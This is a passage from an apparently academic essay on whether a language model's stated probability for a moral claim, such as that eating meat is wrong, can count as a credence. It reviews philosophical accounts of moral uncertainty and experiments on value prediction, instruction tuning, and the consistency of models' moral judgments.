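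The same point applies to ordinary facts, since a perfect predictor of text about the Earth is also compatible with any credence that the Earth is round. Wu notes that updating alone doesn't identify whether a model's evidence samples events or people's reports of them, although a model of how people report and select events could correct the mismatch. We can build such a model for ordinary facts by comparing, for example, what people write about the colour of bananas with actual bananas, and then applying the correction to other fruit. We still need an r for bananas, but this comparison lets us check it. We can't compare moral opinions with the moral facts in this way, so any r for the question about meat has to come from an argument.

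### Treating answers as testimony

One such argument treats each answer as the report of a fairly reliable witness. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, used this idea to study juries. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether eating meat is wrong, and people's errors are independent. The majority in a group of 101 people is then right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

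With a reliability of 60%, each "yes" multiplies the odds that eating meat is wrong by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, the answers "yes, yes, no, yes" raise them to 2.25 to 1, a credence of 69%. If 60 out of 100 people say "yes", the odds are about 3,300 to 1, and if 600 out of 1,000 do, about 10³⁵ to 1. Nobody should be that confident about a moral question because of an opinion poll, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong.

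The assumption that people's errors are independent is the most obvious one to doubt. MacAskill and colleagues list many sources of moral bias, including vested interests, peers, culture, religion, upbringing and evolution, and whole populations can share most of these. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared bias has reduced the population's reliability from 60% to 40%. If 60% of people say "yes", our credence in that answer approaches but never exceeds 80% as the poll grows. Adding respondents averages out individual random errors but not the shared error. The answers are still exchangeable, so a test of exchangeability wouldn't reveal the problem.

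The other assumption is that people are right more often than not. In the example with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, a reliability of 70% with a prior of 75% fits any set of answers as well as a reliability of 30% with a prior of 25%. Asking the same people many moral questions wouldn't let us tell these apart, because we could reverse the right answer to every question, change each person's reliability from 70% to 30%, and get the same predictions.

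We could break the tie by treating a few moral answers as known and checking who gets them right. MacAskill and colleagues think high confidence is reasonable where almost everyone agrees, as on the wrongness of killing an innocent adult. But reliability on easy questions is weak evidence of reliability on hard ones, especially where people have something to lose. Most people enjoy eating meat, so they have a motive to judge it harmless. A meat-eater's admission that eating meat is wrong may therefore be better evidence than a vegan's statement of the same view. Suppose 30% of meat-eaters would admit this if it were true, and 10% if it were false. Each admission would then triple the odds that eating meat is wrong, but we have no way to measure either percentage.

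MacAskill and colleagues use testimony more cautiously. When equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree with us, they argue, we should be less confident in our own view, because those people may have evidence we lack or have avoided a mistake we made. They compare this to two people who add up a bill in their heads and get different totals. The argument assumes only that other people are about as reliable as we are. It supports moving our credence away from 0% and 100%, which seems right, but it doesn't show that we should have 60% credence in a view because 60% of people hold it.

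### Asking better judges

If ordinary opinion is a poor guide, we could ask a model to predict what better judges would say. These might be real experts, such as philosophers who work on the ethics of eating animals, or imaginary people who know all the relevant facts, reason without mistakes and have no stake in the answer.

We can ask actual experts a moral question and measure what share say "yes", so a model can have an ordinary posterior over that share. Suppose 80% of specialists in animal ethics say that eating meat is wrong, compared with 40% of all adults. The specialists may have learned something from study, but people who already care about animals are also more likely to choose the subject, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether learning or selection explains the difference. We could learn more by surveying the same students before and after a course, although a change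 of opinion might reflect the teacher's views rather than the merits of the arguments. There is also no neutral test of who counts as an expert. We can identify good weather forecasters by their record, but we would need to know some of the moral answers to identify good moral judges in the same way.

Imaginary judges avoid these problems only because we specify what they are like, and the specification can decide the question. An ideal judge should presumably be impartial, but a judge who is impartial between people may well approve of eating meat, while one who is impartial between people and pigs almost certainly won't. Nobody can observe the verdict either, and a model would predict it from how people write about wise and impartial people.

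Some philosophers define "wrong" as what an ideal judge would disapprove of. On that definition, a credence that eating meat is wrong is just a credence about the judge's verdict, and r is not needed. But people can reasonably ask whether an ideal judge could be mistaken, and those who think the judge could be will reject the definition.

### Agreement after reflection

A third proposal is that the posterior is about where opinions end up after people have heard the arguments. MacAskill and colleagues give two reasons to take this seriously. If someone is 99% confident in utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should maximise total well-being) and rejects it a year later, they were probably overconfident, so a later change of mind can serve as a proxy for being wrong. They also describe a doctor who doesn't know how much a chimpanzee's welfare matters compared with a human patient's. If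 she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, written after long moral reflection, it seems she should buy it and revise her views before acting.

We could run a version of this with groups by asking 1,000 people a yes-or-no question about eating meat, giving them a month to study and discuss it, and asking them again. A model could predict the second share of "yes" answers from the first share and the arguments, and we could compare its prediction with the observed share. This is the most promising of the three proposals for testing a model, because it turns the question of what people would think on reflection into a forecast that can be shown to be wrong.

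It is less clear that agreement would be evidence of truth. Under the halfway rule, every simulated population ends in complete agreement, although the answers have nothing to do with any fact. Real groups may also agree because their members copy each other. If so, separate groups should settle in different places, like the two meetings that ended at 80% and 20%. If ten groups with no contact all ended near 85% instead, copying within groups would explain that poorly, though a bias common to all humans still might explain it. The groups may also never agree, even within themselves, in which case the proposal gives no answer.

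An opinion can be stable without being confident. MacAskill and colleagues call the stability of a judgment its *robustness* and distinguish it from *certitude*, the degree of certainty. Someone who adopts whatever the latest newspaper says may be very sure each day, but their opinions have no robustness. Someone else may start with a low credence that insects have moral rights, read widely, and finish with the same low credence, now much more robust. A model whose credence stays at 60% after it reads a hundred arguments has a robust credence, whether it weighed the arguments correctly or ignored them.

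### Whether there is anything to have a credence in

All three proposals assume that a person can believe a moral claim to some degree. *Non-cognitivists* deny that moral judgments are ordinary beliefs and think they are closer to desires. On a simple version of the view, someone who says that eating meat is wrong is expressing opposition to it, not describing a fact. *Expressivism* is the matching account of what moral words mean.

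Michael Smith argued in 2002 that moral uncertainty is a problem for the view that moral judgments are desires. How certain we are of a moral judgment can vary independently of how important we think the matter is. A person might be almost sure that breaking a small promise is slightly wrong, but doubt that eating meat is wrong while thinking it would be terrible if it were. A desire has only one strength, which can't represent both certainty and importance. The problem doesn't arise if moral judgments are beliefs, because a person can have a low degree of belief in a claim of great importance.

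Non-cognitivists have tried several ways to supply the missing degree:

| What certainty consists in | Objection |
|---|---|
| How well the desire survives new information | This is robustness, which can vary separately from certainty |
| The strength of a desire to have the desire | A threat can make us want to have a desire without making us any surer that it is right |
| The strength of a belief that the act has some property we approve of, such as increasing happiness | This captures doubt about the facts, but not doubt about whether happiness is what matters |

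MacAskill and colleagues discuss all of these. To answer the last objection, some philosophers replace "increases happiness" with "would be approved of by an ideal advisor". This makes an ideal judge part of what a moral judgment is, so the difficulty of specifying one returns.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that the view can meet Smith's challenge. He uses an attitude called *being for*, which Mark Schroeder introduced to explain how moral words work inside complex sentences. On this account, to think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder, and to think that it is not wrong is to be for not blaming them. The strength of the being for represents how sure someone is, and the strength of the blame represents how wrong they think the act is. *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (Bykvist and Olson 2012) illustrates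 this with two examples. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming tax evaders weakly, while someone who is unsure whether eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong can be weakly for blaming people strongly for it.

Bykvist and Olson accept that this account separates certainty from importance, but they think it gets certainty wrong. Depression can weaken all of a person's motivating attitudes, and on this account it would also make them less sure that charity is right, although it doesn't make anyone less sure that 2 + 2 = 4. A demon could make someone favour praising an act by threatening their family, without changing whether they think the act is right. It is also unclear how to compare the strength of such an attitude with the strength of a belief, yet most of us are clearly more certain of simple arithmetic than of any moral theory.

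Another of their objections concerns whether moral credences can be coherent. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to the maximum, 100%, but desires have no obvious maximum, since we can always imagine wanting something more strongly. Sepielli sets a maximum by stipulating that everyone is fully for the combination "blaming or not blaming". Bykvist and Olson find this absurd because it implies that a person who is strongly but not completely for blaming meat-eaters must be even more strongly for "blaming them or not blaming them", which will happen whatever anyone does. The objection is serious because without a natural maximum, there is no reason for a person's attitudes to "wrong" and "not wrong" to add up to 100%.

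Makins (2022), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, suggests a different substitute for moral doubt: ambivalence, the degree to which a person's attitudes to the same thing conflict. This plausibly describes someone who enjoys bacon but feels bad about pigs. But a person can feel strongly both ways or hardly care either way, and it isn't obvious that either state corresponds to a credence of 50%. If moral doubt is only ambivalence, the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 may be the wrong standard for it.

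This dispute doesn't affect the other three readings of the 60%. Non-cognitivists agree that people answer "yes" or "no", that Maria has attitudes to animals, and that authors differ. A model can have a posterior over how many people oppose eating meat, whether or not their opposition is a belief.

### De Finetti's refusal

De Finetti would have rejected a probability that eating meat is wrong, because nobody could ever check whether it is. He rejected a probability for a bent coin's "unknown probability" of heads for the same reason. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that most interpreters overlook this restriction to verifiable events. The restriction makes sense if probabilities are tools for managing uncertainty.

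The restriction also limits where the idea of coherence applies. If nobody can find out whether eating meat is wrong, nobody can settle the bets in a Dutch book, so the betting test can't distinguish coherent probabilities from incoherent ones. De Finetti later preferred a penalty based on the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, and Berkovitz notes that de Finetti's version excludes events that nobody can verify. This standard therefore doesn't count answers of 60% for "wrong" and 50% for "not wrong" as incoherent.

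One reply is that someone who holds a ticket on "wrong" and another on "not wrong" could immediately exchange the pair for $1, because exactly one of them must win. The loss of 10 cents is then real even if no one settles the moral question. This reply works for people who agree that eating meat either is wrong or isn't, but a non-cognitivist who thinks moral sentences are neither true nor false could refuse to redeem the pair.

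De Finetti never defined verifiability, and Berkovitz says he allowed for verification that is highly theoretical or idealised. He might therefore have accepted a probability for what people would say after a year of discussion, even if nobody organised the discussion. He would have had less use for the proof's extra unknown, which is whether eating meat is wrong. In the proof, this unknown makes no difference to the probability of any answer, so someone interested only in prediction could delete it.

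### Whose credence is it?

Suppose we accept one of these bridges, or simply ask a model for its credence that eating meat is wrong, and get 60%. That number might be the model's own credence or its prediction of what some speaker would write.

Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that, together with desires, helps explain what an agent does. They consider several rules for finding credences in a model's token probabilities and reject them all. To see the problem, suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first word of its reply to a question about meat: "Yes" 36%, "Definitely" 6%, "No" 24%, "Probably" 14%, "Depends" 17%, and other words 3%.

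| Rule | Credence that eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 36% |
| Add other words that mean yes | 42% |
| Divide by the total for words that mean yes or no | 64% |
| Do the same, but count "Probably" as a yes | 70% |

The first rule ignores synonyms. The second lets irrelevant words reduce the credence in both a claim and its negation. The third discards "Probably" and "Depends", which also express attitudes to the claim. The last treats a hesitant yes as a full one. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the confidence that the word expresses. A different wording of the question would give another set of numbers.

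We could instead look for beliefs inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling something in a model's internal activity a belief. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, and the same in form across subjects such as geography and arithmetic. The model should also use it to produce its output. Each requirement can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They reject the argument that a next-word predictor can't have beliefs because its training didn't optimize for truth. Evolution didn't optimize for truth either, they note, but humans still track it in some areas because doing so is useful.

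Researchers look for such beliefs with a *probe*, a small separate program that they train to classify statements as true or false from the model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier test of theirs in which one probe was over 80% accurate on statements of common facts. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had found something that matched truth only on the original statements.

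Moral claims make this problem much harder. Training and testing a probe requires statements with settled answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this rules out contested subjects such as free will. Among settled statements, the ones that are "true" are also the ones that are "true and believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent, so testing for coherence doesn't separate the two. We can use popular misconceptions to tell truth from majority opinion about facts, but doing the same for morality would require a list of popular moral mistakes, and people who disagree about eating meat will disagree about what belongs on it. The probe's results are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the list of answers, which fits people who track the truth and people who err equally well.

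Even a successful probe might not be detecting a belief. Keeling and Street point out that it could instead be detecting something like a desire whose strength happens to correlate with truth. This seems far-fetched for geography, but it is a serious possibility for the question about meat, since non-cognitivists think that human moral judgments are desire-like too.

The probability a model states may also be that of a character it is imitating. Keeling and Street quote researchers who warn that a model could be well calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". A base model continuing an interview with a careful philosopher may write that the probability is about 60%, but write 5% if the person interviewed is a cattle farmer. Both answers can be excellent predictions of what such people say, but they need not reflect the model's own view.

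Averaging over characters doesn't recover one either. If every commenter in the example of the campaign site and the farming site is completely sure of their own opinion, the model's probability for "yes" is still 60%, and that number reflects no moral doubt.

An instruction-tuned model usually speaks as one character, the assistant, so its answers depend less on guesses about the author. That makes the probability the assistant gives a better candidate for a credence, but training may only have taught the model to predict what a helpful assistant would say. Wu suggests distinguishing the two by checking whether a system uses its conclusions in ordinary planning. Two systems could agree on every probability while only one does this, because a system can report someone else's confidence, just as a scientist can calculate from a theory she thinks is false.

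We could apply this to the question about meat by changing the assistant's credence and seeing what else changes. Suppose a strong argument moves its stated figure from 60% to 80%. If it also becomes more reluctant to suggest beef when someone asks for a dinner menu, and the shift persists when we give it a different name and personality, the figure functions at least partly as a credence. If the menus stay the same, or the figure returns to 60% when the character changes, it is more likely to be just something the character says. The experiment on flight recommendations, where researchers replaced a model's internal estimate, shows that a similar test is possible inside the network.

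## Experiments on people's values and on moral judgments

If a model is told that Maria objects to fur farming, it should become more confident that she also objects to eating meat. We can test this kind of inference on real people, because a survey records both answers. We have no such record to check a model's own verdict on whether eating meat is wrong, so experiments on those verdicts mostly look for inconsistency. Results from the survey tests are easier to interpret.

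### Predicting one person's answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 prediction tasks built from over 40 data sources. In one task, the prompt lists up to 21 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, in random order with one person's answers. The model then predicts the same person's answer to another question. A second task uses people's positions on public policy and gives at most two earlier answers.

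Sorensen and colleagues note that the random order makes exchangeability the right assumption. The latent variable here is one person's values, not a population's share of "yes" answers.

Sorensen and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, and nearly all the others showed no clear change. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what the tuning teaches. The tuned models could still use examples for other purposes. On eight tests of general ability, also with examples in the prompt, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. One explanation the researchers suggest is that tuning gives a model such a strong prior that a few examples can't override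 it.

Here are the results for the World Values Survey. The Spectrum-tuned versions had a different kind of training, described below.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 41.1% | 1.74 | 0.020 |
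| Qwen3 14B | Instruction-tuned | 40.6% | 4.35 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3 14B | Spectrum-tuned | 44.3% | 1.48 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 41.6% | 1.57 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 39.4% | 1.76 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Spectrum-tuned | 41.7% | 1.42 | 0.005 |

Instruction tuning reduced accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, but it made Gemma's and Qwen's probabilities much worse. Gemma's log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the probability it gave to the answer the person chose fell from a geometric average of 22% to less than 2%. The tuned Gemma is much too sure of its choices. Llama's probabilities worsened much less, so the effect depends on how developers do the tuning.

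The models did worse on the policy questions. The base Gemma had a loss of 2.50 and the tuned one 10.5. Another task built from the same data has seven possible answers, and spreading probability evenly over seven options gives a loss of 1.95. If the policy questions also have seven, none of the models had a lower loss than an even guess, although all of them picked the right answer more often than chance. Two earlier answers may not give enough information about a person, or the models may have put some probability on words that weren't valid answers.

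These experiments measure how well a model predicts a person's values from examples, but not whether its predictions are exchangeable. Testing this would require giving the model the same person's answers in several orders and comparing the predictions.

### How instruction tuning changes predicted opinions

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a description of a person, ask it a survey question, and treat the reply as one draw from the answers such people would give. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this method with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They gave it 100 combinations of a described person and an opinion question, 50 times each. For 57 of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time.

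They then combined the model's answers for 100 described people on each of 100 questions and compared the totals with real American surveys. On average, 46% of the model's answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. When they asked the model to state the whole distribution in a single reply, the figure fell to 22%. The tuned model therefore contains much more information about the spread of opinion than its individual answers show.

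Instruction tuning appears to cause much of the problem. Jang and colleagues asked models to draw answers from simple distributions given in the prompt, and the tuned version did worse than the base version in all three model families. In OLMo-2, the average mismatch rose from 24% in the base model to 32%, 41% and 44% after three successive stages of tuning. Further pretraining didn't have this effect in Qwen2.5, where a version trained on much more code drew answers slightly better than the original.

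This matters for predictive resampling, where each simulated answer must be drawn at random from the predicted distribution of answers. If a tuned model always answers "yes" when it simulates the next person, every simulated population will be unanimous, and the martingale posterior will put all its probability on 100% "yes", regardless of the model's information about public opinion. Prompting the model to state the distribution avoids this, but gives only a single prediction, not a posterior.

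Jang and colleagues also varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question from one described person to the next. This reduced the mismatch with the real surveys by 21%. The method works because the model's answer is fixed for a given wording but changes when the wording does. The resulting spread looks more like human disagreement, but it comes from the model's inconsistency, not from any uncertainty it represents.

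Scoring models on accuracy alone can hide the loss of variety. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which also uses the World Values Survey, a rule that always predicts a country's most common answer to each question is right 63.2% of the time. None of the models did better, even though the rule predicts the same answer for everyone in a country. In the same study, the first stage of general instruction tuning removed about half of the spread in one model's answers and improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Two common methods of further training on survey answers improved accuracy by 8 to 15 points but narrowed the spread.

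Which model is best also depends on the question. *SimBench* (2025) compared predicted and actual distributions of human responses and found that base models tend to be more accurate when people disagree, and instruction-tuned models when most people agree. This favours a base model for the question about meat, since people disagree on it.

### Whether further training can repair the predictions

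Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on lists of examples from many people and other sources. The examples in each list are in random order, and the log loss is computed only on the answers. This closely follows the earlier argument for why prediction can produce a posterior. The training excluded the World Values Survey and policy data, so the model couldn't have learned these people's answers from it.

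On multiple-choice tasks, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was usually about the same, so the main improvement was in the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. The Spectrum-tuned models also matched whole populations' answers at least as well as the base models in 20 of 21 comparisons.

The same training worked almost as well on models that had already been instruction-tuned. Their average loss on the multiple-choice tasks was 8% higher than when the training started from a base model, compared with 162% higher for ordinary instruction-tuned models. This is consistent with Jang and colleagues' finding that the knowledge survives instruction tuning. However, Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability.

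A different approach is to train a model to imitate a Bayesian. The flight recommendation experiment described earlier used models from Qiu, Sha and colleagues' *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers simulated 624 travellers with different preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. After each of five rounds, they tested the assistant on 100 new choices between three flights, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

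| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B, no extra training | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |

Without extra training, most of the models hardly improved after the first round. Asking for written reasoning or extending the test to 30 rounds didn't help much. Base models did no better, so instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation. Training on the Bayesian model's guesses also helped with other tasks, raising Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on ordinary web shopping.

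Qiu and colleagues then replaced the simulated travellers with 500 people. The untrained models did well from the start, apparently because most people want similar things, such as cheaper flights, but they still didn't improve when given more of a person's choices. A model could likewise predict Maria's moral opinions quite accurately by treating her as typical, without learning anything from what she has said. To detect this, we need to check whether its predictions improve when it is given more of her answers.

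The models trained on the Bayesian's guesses also predicted real people better than the exact Bayesian did. The exact Bayesian assumed that choices always follow preferences, but the participants' choices sometimes didn't. This would matter even more for moral values, since Maria might think eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway.

One follow-up experiment tests part of exchangeability. Tsvilodub and colleagues reordered the first four rounds of each conversation and asked the trained Gemma for its fifth recommendation. It agreed with the exact Bayesian 84% of the time in the original order, and reordering did not change that rate significantly. This is encouraging, but it compares only averages. A model could recommend different flights to the same traveller in the two orders and still agree with the Bayesian 84% of the time in both. The test also covers only the order of past choices, while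 exchangeability constrains future ones too.

### When a changed verdict is incoherent

Researchers usually study a model's own moral judgments by rewording a question and checking whether the verdict changes. A change is incoherent only if the new wording asks the same question and adds no evidence. In that case, the change violates logical coherence, not exchangeability.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They wrote 687 scenarios with a clear answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each scenario offered two actions. They asked about each scenario in six ways that don't change the moral question, using three question formats with the two actions in either order.

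Their measures separate a model's uncertainty from its inconsistency. Let p_z be the model's probabilities for the two actions under wording z, and let p̄ be the average over all n wordings. With H for entropy,

H(p̄) = (1/n) Σ H(p_z) + (1/n) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each wording. The second is the disagreement between wordings. Scherrer and colleagues define consistency as one minus this second term. The table gives these measures, in bits, for three imaginary models asked about eating meat, with "wrong" listed first in one prompt and second in the other.

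| Probability of "wrong" in the two prompts | Average | Uncertainty within wordings | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 80% and 40% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 100% and 20% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.39 |

All three models average 60%, but that average reflects a stable view only in the first. If we asked the third model just once, we would conclude either that it was certain that eating meat is wrong or that it was fairly sure that it isn't.

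Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models, most of which chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear scenarios because their answers depended on how the question was worded. A few, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, had definite preferences in ambiguous scenarios and tended to agree with each other. These models are all from 2023 or earlier, so the study's measures are now more useful than its results.

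Consistency is also a limited goal, since a model that always chose the stricter action would score perfectly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the same scenarios, with the options reversed, only to measure consistency. To judge whether a verdict is sound, it uses other tests, such as whether a model sides with the user regardless of what the user has done.

In a much larger study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts about real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask "Am I the asshole?". GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or answered that they couldn't tell. The four models made about 129,000 judgments of reworded posts. The table also includes tests that changed the instructions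 instead of the story.

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Does the moral question stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Add, remove or alter a minor detail | 7.5% | Almost always |
| Move the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% | Yes |
| Ask for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% | Yes, but the model reasons first |
| Retell the story from another point of view | 24.3% | Not always |
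| Add a remark that suggests who is to blame | 10.8% | No, it may be evidence |
| Remove the instructions and the list of verdicts | 55.0% | No, the model can just give advice |

Repeating the original prompt three times gave differing verdicts in 8.3% of cases on average, so minor details had no clear effect beyond ordinary randomness.

The effects of changing the point of view are harder to interpret. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But one type of rewriting replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?", and someone who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a new point of view can also change how the reader sees a person's intentions or responsibility. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable.

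A remark about blame can also be evidence of who is at fault. When the narrator added that other people had criticised them, the models blamed the narrator more often, as a Bayesian might. The models also blamed the narrator slightly more often when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong. We can't call either response incoherent without knowing how reliable such remarks are.

Moving the instructions is the cleanest test because it leaves the story, the question and the instructions themselves unchanged. It changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although the model's three runs of the original prompt disagreed in only 3.9% of cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 11% and 6.2%. But the two figures for each model come from different samples. The instruction tests used equal numbers of cases with each main verdict, so they included more close cases than the full set. This could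 explain the gap between Claude's two figures, but probably not the gap between GPT-4.1's.

Counting changed verdicts also exaggerates incoherence in close cases. At the study's temperature of 0.4, a model with a steady 60% credence that the narrator is at fault would give that verdict about 73% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree 39% of the time. In the study, 54% of verdicts that no one was at fault changed, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. Comparing probabilities before and after a change would be a better test than comparing single verdicts.

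Four models that reason in writing, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. The models in the study were large and widely used, which makes them a better guide to current models than small ones would be. But they all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradiction rates of up to 78%, but their evidence is much weaker. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three prompts for each of three ethical theories, then gave the 36 prompts to three models with 7 to 20 billion weights. They translated the 108 answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers about the same scenario and theory. The 78% comes from one scenario under duty-based ethics, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all four scenarios, the rate was 25%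 for duty-based ethics and 22% for utilitarianism.

The prompts in a set didn't always ask the same question. In the scenario with the 78% rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband. One prompt says that lying to her breaks a universal duty, and asks whether this is morally correct. Another asks the same about the opposing argument, that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. In a scenario about library funding, one prompt says that helping small branches does more good overall, while another says that sharing funds evenly reduces total library use. A consistent utilitarian should respond differently to these two claims.

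Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. In a worked example, the right choice depends on motives and consequences in one of Llama's answers, and on weighing honesty against harm in another. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency, but most readers would find the two answers compatible. I would not treat the study as evidence about either exchangeability or logical coherence.

### More of a good thing

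Another way to look for incoherence is to change how good an outcome is. Suppose a model prefers giving hens an hour outdoors each day to building a new playground, and prefers giving them four hours to giving them one. It should then prefer four hours outdoors to the playground. If it chooses the playground instead, its preferences are circular.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times with the two options in both orders. This gives 3,000 sequences of seven win rates for each model, p₁ to p₇. A sequence passes if the win rate never falls:

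p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The study covered 16 combinations of model and setting, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, 59.5% of sequences passed. Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%, while GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% with reasoning and 41.3% without. The models recognised the order of the ladders, preferring the better of two versions of the same outcome 97% of the time. Their failures therefore conflict with their own preferences, not just with someone else's ranking, which makes the study a proper test of logical coherence. However, it tests preferences rather than probabilities, and many of the outcomes aren't moral ones.

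The pass rate overstates the problem, because one small dip fails a sequence. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 61% of sequences would pass. The win rates mostly rose with the quality of the outcome, and a smooth upward curve fitted them well.

A flat sequence also passes, so a model that always chose the unrelated outcome would get a perfect score. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average win rates hardly changed from the bottom of the ladder to the top. With reasoning on, only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically clear trend, compared with an average of 77% for all the models. The only base model, GLM-4.5, had the lowest pass rate, at 10.1%. But Ajayi and colleagues scored it with token probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure, while the other models' win rates came from 20 discrete choices, so we can't conclude from its low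 pass rate that instruction tuning makes preferences more coherent.

Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 and slightly for Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for a tuned version of GLM-4.5. Larger models weren't consistently better, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. The subject mattered more than reasoning or size. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. The question about meat concerns both the lives of animals and what people should be free to eat, so it is hard to say which of these figures better predicts how models would do on it.

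### Drift during moral reasoning

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the martingale property to a model's written reasoning. One of its three sets of questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a strongly held opinion and invite others to argue against it. A model reasoned about each opinion step by step, and a second model, usually GPT-4o, read each step and scored the expressed belief from 0 to 1.

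The reasoning adds no evidence from outside the model, much like the invented patients in the earlier drug trial. A Bayesian's belief may still move as the reasoning goes on, but the starting belief shouldn't predict the direction. He and colleagues fitted the line

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

and called the slope M the *Martingale Score*. A positive score means that the model tends to become more confident in whatever it already leaned towards.

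Across six models with three prompts each, the score for r/ChangeMyView was positive and statistically significant in all 18 cases. It averaged 0.103, compared with 0.037 for questions about future events. With a score of 0.103, the 40-point gap between two opinions that start at 30% and 70% grows to about 44 points after one step. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 65 points after five steps. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference. When two copies of a model debated each opinion instead, the score was significant in only 4 of 18 cases.

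Random errors in the second model's scores can't easily explain these results. If it happened to score an early step too high, the next score would usually be lower, which would push M below zero. A systematic error could explain them, though. People often begin an argument cautiously and end it firmly, and models may write the same way. If the second model scored the early steps 9% closer to 50% than the belief really was, M would be about 0.10 even if the belief never changed. However, higher scores on the forecasting questions went with less accurate forecasts, so at least some of the drift seems to be real.

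The Martingale Score can also miss a violation. If a model became 5 points more confident in every opinion, whatever its initial confidence, the slope would be zero. The constant in the equation would show this drift, but the score doesn't include the constant.

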